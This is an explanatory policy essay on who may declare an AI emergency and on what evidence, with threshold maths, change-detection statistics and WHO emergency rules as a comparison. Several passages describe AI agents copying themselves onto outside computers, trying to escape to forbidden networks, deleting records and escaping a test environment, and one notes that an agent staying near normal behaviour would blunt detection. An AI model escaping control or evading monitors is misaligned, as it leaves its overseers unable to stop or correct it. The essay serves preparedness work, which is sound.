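# Declaring an AI emergency: who may do it, and on what evidence

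## What does declaring an emergency do?

An emergency declaration is a formal decision that an emergency exists. A law or plan names in advance the person or body who may make that decision, called the declarer. The declaration starts a response, gives officials powers they don't ordinarily have, or does both. Health ministers can declare public health emergencies, nuclear plant operators declare emergencies at their own sites, and mayors and governors declare emergencies for floods and storms.

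Artificial intelligence (AI) has no settled equivalent, though governments have begun to plan for one. In April 2025 President Xi Jinping called on China to build systems for AI risk warning and emergency response, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). A few months later, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) examined loss of control in a study for the research institute RAND, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*. Loss of control means that an AI system acts outside its operator's authority and nobody can promptly stop it. The study found no clear threshold at which such an incident should trigger an emergency response.

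### Five steps

Five things happen in an emergency, and people tend to conflate them in everyday speech. Somebody detects a problem, somebody notifies an authority, the declarer declares an emergency, people respond, and eventually an official ends the emergency or it expires.

Detection, notification and response can all happen without a declaration. Suppose a hospital laboratory finds an unfamiliar virus in three patients and rings the state health department. Nobody has to declare an emergency as a result, and doctors may isolate the patients and trace their contacts the same afternoon. The US Secretary of Health and Human Services may also help states to control an epidemic without a declaration, according to *Legal Authority of the Secretary*, by ASPR, the preparedness office in the Secretary's department. The Secretary can also open one of the emergency funds beforehand, if an emergency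 "has significant potential to imminently occur".

A company can report an AI incident on time and in full, and it may still be nobody's job to decide whether the incident is an emergency. The European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most capable AI models, both require companies to report certain incidents. *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* (2026), The Future Society's account of a closed-door meeting of 36 experts in London, points out that neither law settles whether a report should bring automatic consequences or only be kept on file.

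### What changes once someone declares

Declaring an emergency most obviously changes legal powers. After declaring a public health emergency, the US health secretary can hire temporary staff without the usual competition and extend deadlines for official reports, according to ASPR's *A Public Health Emergency Declaration*. Certain drug-tracing rules also automatically stop applying to emergency supplies. But the Secretary can relax the requirements of Medicare and Medicaid, the public health-insurance programmes, only if the President has also declared an emergency or disaster. Secretary Alex Azar declared a public health emergency over COVID-19 on January 31, 2020, and the President's declarations followed on March 13, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Emergency Authorities Under the National Emergencies Act*. Azar therefore could not relax those requirements for the first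 six weeks.

An emergency declaration often brings money as well as powers. One of the President's COVID-19 declarations, under the Stafford Act, the federal disaster-relief law, made up to $50 billion available to states, territories and localities (Sidhu, *The Meaning of Last Week's COVID-19 Emergency Declaration*).

A declaration can also add to or remove other people's duties. A flood emergency may require residents to leave their homes. The American health declaration mostly lifts duties, including paperwork, deadlines and some privacy rules. An AI emergency would probably call for powers to impose duties. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) considers an unreleased model that copies itself onto rented computers. It lists legal powers that a government might need to stop the model, including access to the companies that rent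 out the computers and a mandatory shutdown. Declaring an emergency gives an official such powers only if a law already provides for them.

Public attention is the least tangible effect. An official who declares an emergency tells everyone else that ordinary priorities no longer hold, and the World Health Organization's international alarm works largely in this way. People may still not obey. Chatham House, the London institute for international affairs, observes that authority tends to concentrate temporarily in a crisis. Decisions come quickly if others accept that authority as legitimate, but responses fragment or stall if they contest it. Chatham House also finds that crises speed up the use of existing procedures but rarely create new ones.

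### The parts of a declaration rule

Any rule for declaring an emergency has to settle the same few questions, even if some are left unwritten. ASPR's summary and the text of the statute, reproduced in OpenJurist's *42 USC 247d*, show how American public health law settles them.

| Part | Question | US public health emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Declarer | Who may declare? | The Secretary of Health and Human Services |
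| Admissible evidence | What may, or must, the declarer rely on? | No fixed list; the Secretary consults public health officials as necessary |
| Threshold | How bad, or how likely, must the event be? | A disease or disorder "presents a public health emergency", or such an emergency "otherwise exists" |
| Time limit | How soon must the declarer decide? | No deadline for the decision |
| Powers unlocked | What may officials now do? | Make grants and contracts, spend emergency funds, waive certain rules, appoint temporary staff |
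| Review | Who checks the decision? | Congress receives notice within 48 hours, and later a report on any spending from the Public Health Emergency Fund |
| Expiry | When does it end? | After 90 days unless the Secretary extends it, or sooner if the Secretary declares the emergency over |

In practice, a public health emergency exists when the Secretary determines that one does, because Congress set no numerical threshold and left the decision to the Secretary's judgement. The Secretary declares, renews and ends the emergency, and notifies Congress but does not need its approval. The main check in the rule itself is the 90-day limit, which requires the Secretary to decide again about four times a year in a long emergency.

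A gap in a rule may become visible only in an emergency. If an official has no deadline for declaring one, for example, waiting for better evidence breaks no rule. The experts whom The Future Society convened worried more about who makes the declaration than about the deadline. The Future Society warns that ambiguity over who has authority wastes critical time, and it recommends that governments create emergency powers for AI with explicit activation thresholds and defined leadership roles. Mengesha and colleagues likewise argue that a state needs to know who will act, and with what authority and resources, well before an AI system crosses any threshold.

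### Fixed and discretionary triggers

The condition that permits or requires a declaration is its trigger. A fixed trigger is one that the drafters specify in advance, such as a number of deaths or an instrument reading, and it leaves little to judge. A discretionary trigger requires the declarer to judge, for example, whether an outbreak is "significant".

Suppose a town has a river gauge on its bridge. Under a fixed rule, the mayor must declare a flood emergency when the gauge reads 4 metres or more, and may not declare one otherwise. One night a storm fills a stream that joins the river below the bridge. The lower streets flood, but the mayor can't declare an emergency because the gauge reads only 3.2 metres. A month later, branches jam against the bridge and water backs up behind them. The gauge reads 4.1 metres, so the mayor has to declare an emergency, and 2,000 people evacuate even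 though their houses are dry.

The council then changes the rule so that the mayor may declare an emergency whenever serious flooding is likely. In the next storm, the water is at 3.7 metres and rising, the forecaster puts the chance of a flood at about even, and the summer fair opens in the morning. The mayor waits for one more reading, and by the time it arrives, the road out of town is under water. After being criticised, the mayor declares an emergency three times the next spring. The river stays within its banks each time, and at the fourth warning many residents stay at home.

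A mixed rule would do better, under which the mayor must declare an emergency when the gauge reads 4 metres and may declare one sooner on other evidence, such as calls from the lower streets. But this would work badly if the gauge belonged to a mill and only the mill's owner could read it.

Existing AI rules use both numerical and qualitative triggers. Under California's SB 53, an event must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy property worth over $1 billion. The EU's AI Act uses phrases such as serious harm to a person's health, for which companies have no measurable standard, according to *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026). The paper also notes that California's thresholds would miss some harmful events, such as a breach that affects 10,000 users and causes documented psychological harm. Stock exchanges don't need anyone to declare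 an emergency, because their circuit breakers halt trading once prices swing past a preset limit. The Future Society suggests that AI companies build something similar into their systems.

Some AI companies have voluntarily adopted fixed triggers called "if-then commitments," under which the company applies a certain protection if a model shows a certain dangerous ability. Mengesha and colleagues note that published thresholds differ substantially between companies, and that there is no reliable way to confirm whether a model has crossed one. A dispute over whether it has can block joint action, even when the written rule looks precise.

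### Basic AI terms

An AI model is a program that learns its behaviour from data, through training, instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Training produces the model's weights, a very large set of numbers. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model, so if a thief copies them, the owner cannot take the model back. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time.

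The developer is the company that trains a model and usually runs it. A deployer is a business that builds someone else's model into its own product or service. An agent is a model with tools, such as a web browser or the ability to run code, that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision. Safeguards are measures that limit what a model does or who can use it. They include training a model to refuse certain requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, and confining a model under test to a sealed computer environment.

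### Incident, emergency and crisis

Gomez and colleagues report that Nguyen (2025), in an explainer for The Future Society, distinguished AI incidents from AI emergencies and AI crises and proposed crisis preparedness as a policy goal. The three terms have no agreed legal meaning in AI, but they help identify who has to act.

If a coding agent deletes a company's database and the company restores it from a backup, that is an incident, meaning an event in which an AI system causes harm or, on wider definitions, nearly does. If the same agent deletes records at hundreds of hospitals in one afternoon, that is an emergency, because the hospitals' own technicians cannot cope and somebody with wider authority has to act at once. It becomes a crisis if governments then disagree over whether to switch the model off and patients no longer know which hospitals are safe. *When an Incident Becomes a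 Crisis*, a trade article on corporate resilience in Disaster Recovery Journal, similarly says that a technical failure becomes a crisis when its consequences need executive authority, accountability to outsiders and coordinated communication well beyond the team that handled the original fault.

Even the meaning of "incident" is disputed. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) compares the definitions used by public collections of AI incidents. The AI Incident Database counts both alleged harm and near harm. AIAAIC, another collection, defines an incident as an event that becomes public, so a failure that a developer contained and kept quiet would not qualify. The Future Society's experts made a related distinction between damage-centred definitions, which require proven harm, and concern-centred ones, which also include hazards and near misses (events that could have caused serious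 harm but did not). They also disagreed over whether deliberate misuse belongs in the same category as malfunction.

Emergency declarations are poorly suited to slow harm. Gomez and colleagues cite OpenAI's estimate that about 500,000 weekly ChatGPT users have risk factors for conditions such as psychosis and mania. Such harm has no definite start and no obvious end, so whoever declares emergencies would have to declare a permanent one or none at all. Gomez and colleagues suggest following the example of banks, which track fraud losses against a baseline and refer the matter to a body with wider authority when losses exceed a set tolerance. The trigger would then be an abnormal change in the rate, severity or distribution of harm. This would require agreed categories of harm and continuous data from developers, neither of which currently exists.

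### What the developer can and cannot see

Anyone on the riverbank can see a flood. AI presents two difficulties that floods do not.

Harm may occur where the developer cannot see it. A developer may see a model help a user towards a biological weapon, or see a thief copy the model's weights, but any injury happens later and somewhere else. Deployers see more of the effects but know less about the model. The Future Society adds that confidentiality clauses in contracts between developers and deployers typically prevent each from seeing the other's data. Harm can also fall on a third party. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, from the Institute for Law & AI, recounts how OpenAI's models escaped a test environment in July 2026 and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

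The developer may be the only party able to recognise that anything has happened. Somani and colleagues found that current detection methods rely on tests before release and monitoring by developers themselves, with limited checking by independent evaluators. Companies also use new models internally before releasing them, often where outside documentation rules don't apply. Gomez and colleagues call this "detection asymmetry" and add that developers, who see the early signs, have the least institutional incentive to report them.

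A developer that holds the evidence may still not understand it. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) defines a serious AI hazard by what an event "could plausibly lead to". *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) objects that a developer's incident team may be unable to judge this, especially if nobody on call knows the relevant field, such as water infrastructure. The paper proposes that developers write a national security case in advance, so that staff have a clearer procedure for deciding what counts, but it concedes that some events would still be hard to classify.

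People outside a developer sometimes have evidence of an incident too. Gomez and colleagues applied a flowchart of eight criteria to ten incidents, escalating five for international coordination, marking two for an alert and discarding three. In one of the ten, outside security researchers got into an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, in under three minutes. In another, intelligence analysts, journalists and media auditors uncovered a Russian influence campaign that would not have shown up even in pooled data from every developer. These ten cases, which the team chose and judged itself, cannot show how often only the developer has the evidence. If an event stays inside a developer's own systems, though, an outsider deciding whether to declare an emergency would probably depend on the company's report or on an employee willing to speak.

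## How sure must the declarer be?

Suppose a developer reports that one of its agents may be copying itself onto outside computers. The evidence is suggestive but incomplete, and the declarer must decide whether to start a response now or wait for more. The strength of evidence needed depends on how much the response would cost and how much harm it would prevent. Richardson writes in *Predictability and economic value*, a paper for the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, that meteorologists have used a rule of this kind since the early twentieth century.

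### The cost-loss rule

A highway manager decides each evening whether to grit the roads. Gritting costs C. If ice forms on untreated roads, the accidents and delays cost L. On nights when the chance of ice is p, not gritting costs pL on average, so gritting is cheaper when p is greater than C/L.

A response to an emergency usually prevents only part of the harm. If it averts a fraction e of the loss, responding costs C plus the expected loss that remains, p(1 − e)L, while doing nothing costs pL. Responding is cheaper on average when

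p > C/(eL).

Richardson gives a more general form of the same result, in which the threshold is the cost of acting divided by the part of the loss that acting can prevent.

The dollar figures and AI probabilities from here on are illustrative. Taking a suspect model offline costs $20 million, the event would cause $2 billion in losses, and the response would avert half of them. The threshold is then 20/(0.5 × 2,000), or 2%. At 2%, 49 responses in 50 are unnecessary, but the rule still breaks even, because 50 responses cost $1 billion and the one necessary response saves $1 billion. A declarer who follows the rule will therefore be "wrong" most of the time when the evidence is near the threshold.

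Low thresholds are common in ordinary business. Richardson collects estimates of C/L from several trades: 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.02 to 0.05 for orchards and 0.125 for winter gritting. Each user needs a different threshold, so a forecaster who issues only a yes or a no serves some of them badly. In one winter's European rain forecasts, a yes-or-no forecast was worthless to users whose ratio was below 0.2 or above 0.6, while probabilities helped a much wider range of users. The same applies to a developer's report. A company that tells the authorities only whether it considers an event an emergency has already applied its own threshold, but if it gives a probability and the evidence behind it, the declarer can apply the public's threshold instead.

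### Why a developer would wait longer

A developer that shuts down its own model pays the whole $20 million, but much of the $2 billion loss would fall on other people. If the developer bears a tenth of that loss, or $200 million, the response saves it half of that, $100 million, so its threshold is 20/100, or 20%. Between 2% and 20%, a response is worthwhile for society but not for the developer.

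More generally, anyone's private threshold is society's threshold multiplied by their share of the cost and divided by their share of the loss. A law that made the developer liable for the whole loss would bring its threshold down to 2%, provided the company could pay $2 billion. A fund that reimbursed nine-tenths of the shutdown cost would do the same. Some of the developer's costs aren't costs to society, which widens the gap between the developer's threshold and society's. For example, if customers move to a rival during the shutdown, the rival gains the revenue that the developer loses.

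A public official who expects blame for an unnecessary shutdown, but not for a disaster that nobody foresaw, will also wait too long.

### What one alarm is worth

An alarm alone doesn't give the probability the rule requires. Bayes' theorem combines the alarm with the base rate, which is the share of examined cases that are real events. Suppose a developer's monitoring software examines unusual episodes, of which 1 in 1,000 is a real event. The software flags 90% of the real events and 1% of the harmless episodes.

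In a million episodes there are 1,000 real events, and the software flags 900 of them. It also flags 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless episodes, so only about 8% of its 10,890 alarms are real. That is above society's threshold and below the developer's, so society should act on the alarm but the developer would wait. Responding to every alarm means about 12 responses for each real event caught, which together cost $240 million and avert $1 billion in losses. Only $100 million of those losses would have fallen on the developer.

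The answer depends heavily on the base rate, even if the software stays the same:

| Base rate | Chance that an alarm is real | Should society respond? | Would the developer respond? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 48% | Yes | Yes |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8% | Yes | No |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% | No | No |

A second alarm helps a lot if it is independent of the first. With a base rate of 1 in 1,000, two independent alarms of this quality raise the probability to 89%, and even the developer would respond. But two detectors that read the same logs tend to make the same mistakes, so the second alarm adds much less.

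### What waiting buys and costs

A declarer who waits may learn that the alarm was false and save the $20 million, but the event may also spread, so that a response averts less of the loss. If e halves each day, the threshold doubles each day, from 2% to 4% after one day, 8% after two and 16% after three. By the third day, the original alarm, at 8%, no longer justifies a response. The threshold passes 100% during the sixth day, and after that a response isn't worth its cost even if the declarer is certain.

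Suppose investigators can establish the truth in exactly one day. The expected costs, after an alarm with an 8% chance of being real, are:

| Choice | Cost to society | Cost to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | $165 million | $17 million |
| Respond at once | $103 million | $28 million |
| Wait a day, then respond if the event is real | $126 million | $14 million |

Society should respond at once, because a day's delay costs more than the information gained is worth. If e stayed at 0.5 all day, waiting would cost society only $84 million and would be the better choice. The developer prefers to wait in either case. A company that asks for another day to investigate may therefore be sincere, and right about its own interests, while imposing an expected cost of $23 million on society. Estimating how fast e actually falls requires records of past emergencies.

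### Evidence that arrives hour by hour

Monitoring usually produces a stream of weak signals instead of one alarm. The declarer or the software has to decide when the stream has changed for the worse. Requiring less evidence catches real changes sooner but raises more false alarms.

In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page proposed the cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, which is still a standard method. As *Beyond boundaries* (Bartroff and Tartakovsky, 2024) describes it, the watcher keeps a running score. Each new observation changes the score by the natural logarithm of the ratio between its probability after a harmful change and its probability before one. The score therefore rises when the observation is more likely after a change and falls when it is less likely. It can never fall below zero, so a long quiet period can't push it so low that it hides a later change. The alarm goes off when the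 score reaches a set level.

Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution*, showed that simple rules can be close to the best possible at this task. His measure was the worst-case average delay, whenever the change happens and whatever came before it. As false alarms become rare, the shortest achievable delay approaches

ln(G)/D,

where G is the mean time between false alarms and D is the information gained per unit of time once the change has happened. D is the average amount that each observation then adds to the score before the floor at zero is applied, a quantity that statisticians call the Kullback–Leibler divergence. *Quickest Change Detection for Unnormalized Statistical Models* (2023) gives the formula and notes that CUSUM is exactly optimal on Lorden's measure.

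For example, a developer checks every hour whether any agent has tried to reach a forbidden network address. Normally, 10% of hours include an attempt. Once an agent starts trying to escape, 50% do. An hour with an attempt is then five times as likely as before, so it adds ln(5), or 1.61, to the score, while an hour without one subtracts 0.59. After the change, the score rises on average by half of 1.61 minus half of 0.59, so D is about 0.51 per hour.

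The developer will accept one false alarm a year, or one every 8,760 hours, so it sets the alarm at the natural logarithm of 8,760, which is about 9.1. Starting from zero, six attempts in six consecutive hours would set it off. The expected delay is about 9.1/0.51, or 18 hours.

If the developer accepts a false alarm only once in ten years, the delay grows to about 22 hours. Cutting false alarms tenfold adds less than five hours because the delay depends on the logarithm of G. A weaker signal lengthens the delay far more. If attempts rise from 10% of hours to only 20%, D falls to 0.044 and the delay is about eight and a half days. With e halving every day, that is too late for the response to be worthwhile.

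So better data can help more than a more sensitive alarm. Doubling D in the first case saves nine hours, while accepting a false alarm every month instead of every year saves five. An agent that kept its behaviour close to normal would make D small, and no alarm level would fully make up for that.

The formula is an approximation that holds when false alarms are rare. The basic test assumes that the watcher knows what the data look like before and after the change. Bartroff and Tartakovsky describe a version for changes of unknown size, which Lorden showed to be nearly as good in the limit. Even this version needs a reliable picture of normal behaviour, which a developer that releases new models and tools every few weeks may not have.

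### Do false alarms wear out trust?

The calculation so far assumes that each false alarm costs $20 million and does no other harm. If people stop responding after too many false alarms, the harm is greater. American tornado warnings are a good test of whether this happens, since about three-quarters of them are false alarms.

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared casualties from tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 in areas with different false-alarm ratios, the share of warnings that no tornado follows. Where the ratio was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher and injuries 14% to 32% higher, other things being equal. The benefit of longer warning times was about as large as the harm from false alarms. They concluded that the National Weather Service couldn't reduce casualties by accepting more false alarms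 to detect more tornadoes, or by detecting fewer tornadoes to avoid false alarms.

The service has since done the reverse, adopting "a higher threshold for warning" without its forecasters becoming more skilful, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*. Forecasters raised fewer false alarms but missed more tornadoes. Simmons told the newspaper that reducing false alarms had merit, although his earlier estimate suggests casualties would stay about the same.

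Casualty figures are indirect evidence, because they don't show who took shelter. Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, asked people within a month of each warning what they had done. A county's real false-alarm ratio predicted whether residents took protective action, but it didn't predict how common they thought false alarms were. The team also notes that most earlier research, including work on hurricanes and floods, had found no effect of false alarms on behaviour.

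Lim, Liu and Egnoto found no effect either in *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019). In four surveys of about 4,000 people in the southeastern United States, neither a county's false-alarm ratio nor its number of warnings predicted whether people took protective action. People who thought false alarms were more common were, if anything, more likely to shelter. But about 30% of respondents lived in counties where every recorded warning had been false, and the average ratio was close to 90%. The surveys are therefore weak evidence about what happens when false alarms go from rare to common.

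Roulston and Smith's *The boy who cried wolf* adds compliance to the cost-loss rule, as the probability q that people act on a warning. If q is fixed, the best threshold doesn't change, because poor compliance reduces the cost and benefit of a warning in the same proportion. A declarer has reason to raise the threshold only if false alarms make people less likely to act on later warnings.

The rule can account for that effect. If each false alarm does F dollars of damage to later responses, the threshold becomes (C + F)/(eL + F). If F is $20 million, the same as the cost of the response, the threshold rises from 2% to about 4%. Society should ignore the 8% alarm only if F exceeds $68 million. The tornado studies don't settle what F would be for AI, because they concern households that hear sirens, whereas the first people to respond to an AI emergency would be company engineers and officials,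 who can learn afterwards why an alarm was false.

### Where the rule breaks down

The rule assumes that the declarer knows p. *Early warning of road icing from antecedent meteorological conditions* (2026) treats C/L as the optimal threshold only when forecasts are perfectly calibrated, which means that events given a 10% chance happen 10% of the time. Weather forecasters can check their probabilities against years of weather records and correct them. Nobody has a comparable record of AI systems escaping control, so when an expert estimates 5%, the true probability could be 0.5% or 30%.

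The declarer can still use the rule to test whether the uncertainty matters. If every credible estimate is above 2%, nobody needs to agree on one. If some are above 2% and others below, more evidence would be useful, and the declarer knows how precise it needs to be.

The rule is harder to apply to irreversible harm. It minimises average cost over many decisions, but a low average doesn't help a city that loses its water supply for a month. Richardson shows that a risk-averse decision-maker, who prefers a certain loss to the risk of a much larger one, should act at a lower probability than C/(eL). He also assumes that the consequences don't change with time, whereas permanent harm removes choices the declarer would have had later.

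Assuming a very large loss doesn't solve this. If L is $200 billion instead of $2 billion, the threshold falls to 0.02%, or 1 in 5,000. The base rate in the earlier example was 1 in 1,000, which is already above that threshold, so the declarer would have to respond to every unusual episode, even without an alarm. At that point society needs permanent safeguards rather than an endless emergency.

A response can also do serious damage. Suppose hospitals use the suspect model, and shutting it down causes $180 million of harm to patients and other users. The total cost of the response is now $200 million, and society's threshold rises to 20%. The developer's threshold is also 20% if it bears none of the added harm. If the shutdown hurt users any more than this, the developer would be too ready to switch the model off. A developer's private interests can therefore make it either too quick or too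 slow to respond. If a response makes the event worse, for example by prompting a thief to publish stolen model weights, then e is negative and no probability justifies the response.

### Starting with a step that can be undone

The declarer has options between a full shutdown and doing nothing. Suppose the developer can cut the suspect agent's outside connections for a day, at a cost of $1 million, while everything else keeps running. The pause stops the event from spreading, so e is still 0.5 when the investigators finish. If the alarm was false, the developer restores the connections.

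Society's expected cost is then $85 million, compared with $103 million for an immediate shutdown and $126 million for waiting without a pause. The pause also requires much less evidence than a shutdown. It costs $1 million more than a day of unprotected waiting, but keeps $500 million of losses avertable if the event is real. It is therefore worthwhile whenever the probability of a real event exceeds 0.2%, a tenth of the threshold for a shutdown.

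A pause also improves the developer's incentives. The developer's expected cost falls to $11 million, below the $14 million expected cost of waiting, so the company that refused to shut down at 8% would choose to pause at 8% without an order. Proposals for graduated shutdown orders rest on similar reasoning.

This argument depends on the pause being cheap, effective and reversible. If the agent has already copied itself elsewhere, cutting its connections achieves little. If hospitals depend on those connections, the pause may cost far more than $1 million, and restoring service won't undo the harm to patients. The investigators must also use the time, because each daily renewal costs another $1 million and brings the declarer no closer to a decision if they have learned nothing.

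## Who declares a public health emergency, and on what grounds?

A government that finds a new disease is in a similar position to a developer that finds a misbehaving agent. The government holds patient records and laboratory samples, it risks losing trade and tourism if it reports the disease, and much of the harm from not reporting it falls on other people. The main international rules for this problem are the International Health Regulations, which member states of the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted in their present form in 2005. The regulations legally bind 196 countries, according to WHO's *International Health Regulations*.

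Governments must notify the WHO of certain events, and the WHO's Director-General decides whether to declare a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC). Governments use something close to a checklist to decide whether they must notify, but the declaration depends on the Director-General's judgement.

### What a government must report

The current text, which accompanies WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024), requires national health authorities to be able to assess every urgent report within 48 hours. If the authority concludes that an event may be a PHEIC, the government then has 24 hours to notify WHO. Local officials must pass reports upwards immediately, but no deadline can cover the time before a doctor recognises that something is wrong.

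For four diseases a single case is enough: smallpox, polio caused by wild virus, human influenza of a new subtype, and SARS, the respiratory disease that spread internationally in 2003. This is a fixed trigger. For other events, officials work through four questions in Annex 2 of the Regulations:

1. Does the event have a serious impact on public health?
2. Is it unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
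4. Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

If the answer to any two of the questions is yes, the government must notify the WHO. Officials must always apply the questions to certain diseases, including cholera, yellow fever and Ebola. The 2024 amendments add clusters of severe respiratory disease with an unknown or novel cause to that list.

Suppose three nurses in a port city develop severe pneumonia and the laboratory can't identify the cause. The unknown cause makes the event unusual, and illness among health staff counts towards a serious impact, so the government must notify the WHO even though nobody has died and nobody knows whether the disease spreads between people. Under the guidance in Annex 2, an event can have a serious impact "even if no or very few human cases have yet been identified". Notification can therefore have a pre-harm trigger,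 one that an event can meet before anyone confirms an injury.

Each of the four questions has several parts, and officials must answer yes to a question if the answer to any of its parts is yes. They must answer yes to the question about travel and trade if foreign officials or international media have asked for more information. An unusual event that foreign journalists are asking about is therefore notifiable, even if it has made few people ill.

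Such a low threshold makes sense if notifying the WHO does a country little harm, and the Regulations are meant to limit that harm. The WHO generally may not share a government's notification with other countries unless the Director-General declares a PHEIC, the WHO confirms international spread, control measures look likely to fail, or a large movement of people or goods needs immediate international controls. Governments may still fear a leak, and the Regulations provide no compensation for lost trade.

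If officials don't know enough to answer the questions, the government "should" keep the WHO informed and consult it about what to do. Before the 2024 amendments, the wording was "may" instead of "should".

### When a government stays silent

The WHO may use reports from any source, such as a hospital doctor or a newspaper, without waiting for a government to notify it. Governments must also tell it, within 24 hours as far as practicable, about evidence of a risk abroad, such as a sick traveller or a contaminated shipment.

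Before acting on an unofficial report, the WHO must ask the government concerned to verify it. The government has 24 hours to reply or at least acknowledge the request, and to supply whatever public health information is available. The WHO then offers to help assess the danger, which may include sending experts. If the government refuses this offer and the risk is serious enough, the WHO should tell other countries what it knows. The 2024 amendments also changed this "should" from "may".

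The WHO has no power to enter a country, seize samples or fine a government that hides an outbreak. The 2024 amendments created a committee of member states to improve compliance, but it must work in a "non-adversarial, non-punitive" way. A government's main reason to answer the WHO's questions is that the information may get out anyway. Information from other sources is still valuable, because it lets the WHO start asking questions before the government, which has the best evidence, has decided to report.

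### The Director-General's decision

Under the International Health Regulations, a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC) is an "extraordinary event" that poses a public health risk to other countries through the international spread of disease and may require a coordinated international response. The Regulations don't define "extraordinary" or set a minimum number of cases, deaths or countries. A government that answers yes to all four questions in Annex 2 must notify the WHO, but the Director-General can still decide not to declare a PHEIC.

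Under Article 12 of the Regulations, a Director-General who thinks that a PHEIC is occurring first consults the affected country's government. If they can't agree within 48 hours, the Director-General puts the question to an Emergency Committee of outside experts and then makes the final decision. The government can present its case to the committee but can't postpone the meeting or veto the decision.

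The Director-General must consider five things:

- information from the affected countries;
- the questions in Annex 2;
- the Emergency Committee's advice;
- scientific principles and the available evidence;
- the risks to human health, of international spread and of interference with international traffic.

The Regulations give no weights to these factors. The Director-General also chooses the committee's members from a roster of experts, and should include at least one nominated by the affected country. When member states adopted the 2024 amendments, they asked the Director-General to develop a risk-assessment approach for these decisions and review it regularly with them, according to WHO's *Amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)*. That may make the reasoning more consistent, but the Director-General still makes the decision.

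Declaring a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC) gives the WHO little power. The Director-General issues temporary recommendations, for example on screening travellers, but governments may ignore them. The recommendations expire after three months unless the Director-General extends them. The PHEIC itself has no expiry date and lasts until the Director-General ends it. The polio PHEIC, declared in May 2014, was still in force in 2025.

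### The new tier, and whom it binds

The 2024 amendments added a higher level of alarm, the pandemic emergency. It is a PHEIC caused by a communicable disease that meets four further conditions:

- it is spreading widely to and within several countries;
- it is exceeding the capacity of their health systems;
- it is causing substantial social or economic disruption;
- it requires rapid, equitable and closely coordinated international action across whole governments and societies.

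A high risk is enough to meet each of the first three conditions, so the Director-General could declare a pandemic emergency while hospitals still had empty beds. The Director-General uses the same procedure to decide first whether the event is a PHEIC and then whether it is also a pandemic emergency.

Member states rejected a proposal for an "early action alert", a lower tier for events that fall short of a PHEIC but still need WHO recommendations. The lowest formal declaration therefore requires an "extraordinary" event. Below that level, the WHO can advise governments and share some information, but the Director-General cannot issue a lower-level alert while evidence is still coming in.

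The amended text took effect on September 19, 2025, and WHO lists it as applying to 182 of the 196 countries. Eleven governments rejected the 2024 amendments. Seven, including Canada and Germany, did so because they first needed parliamentary approval. The other four, Argentina, Israel, Italy and the United States, appear to have had political objections. Iran, New Zealand and Slovakia had rejected an earlier change that shortened the waiting period for amendments, so the new text wasn't due to take effect for them until September 2026.

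The older text still binds the governments that rejected the new one. They must notify the WHO of outbreaks, and the Director-General can declare a PHEIC over an event on their territory. It is less clear what a pandemic emergency would mean for a government that never accepted the term.

### Who really decides?

In 2022, Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus declared a PHEIC for mpox without the Emergency Committee's backing. Mpox, a viral disease related to smallpox, had begun to spread that May in dozens of countries where it had been rare, mostly among men who have sex with men. In June the committee advised Tedros not to declare a PHEIC. It met again on July 21 and couldn't reach a consensus. Tedros told reporters that nine members had opposed a declaration and six had supported one. He declared the PHEIC on July 23. By then, 75 countries and territories had reported more than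 16,000 cases and five deaths.

The members all saw the same figures. Opponents of a declaration noted that the WHO still rated the global risk as moderate, that a dozen countries in Europe and the Americas had most of the cases, and that few patients became severely ill. They also feared that a declaration would increase the stigma on gay and bisexual men. Supporters replied that the number of affected countries was growing, that official counts were probably too low, and that the virus might become permanently established in humans. More data would have settled only part of this dispute, because the members also disagreed about how bad an event must be to count as extraordinary and whether declaring an emergency would itself do harm.

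Tedros had gone against most of his advisers, and no body could overrule him. But he usually follows the committee. In October 2018 he accepted its advice not to declare a PHEIC over an Ebola outbreak that had killed at least 139 people in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, according to Sharjah24's *DRC Ebola outbreak not global emergency 'at this time'*. In February 2025 he kept in force the PHEIC he had declared in August 2024 over a second mpox upsurge. WHO's *Third Meeting of the International Health Regulations (2005) Emergency Committee* (2025) records that the committee's advice was unanimous. He ended that PHEIC in September 2025 and declared no new one that year. The law lets the Director-General ignore a unanimous committee, but the 2022 decision doesn't show that Tedros would, because six members agreed with him.

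In May 2026 WHO Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus declared a public health emergency of international concern before any committee had met. WHO's African regional office reported that on May 15 a laboratory in Kinshasa confirmed Ebola disease caused by the rare Bundibugyo virus in people from Ituri, a province in the east of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Tedros consulted the governments of that country and Uganda, then declared the emergency in a statement dated May 17.

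The evidence was thin by ordinary scientific standards. WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) lists eight confirmed cases, 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths in Ituri, and two confirmed cases in Kampala, Uganda, with no apparent link to each other. The WHO admitted "significant uncertainties" about how many people had the virus and how far it had spread, but treated some of this uncertainty as a reason to act. Eight of the first 13 samples had tested positive and travellers had already carried the virus to Kampala, so the outbreak was probably much larger than the official count. There was also no approved vaccine or treatment for this virus.

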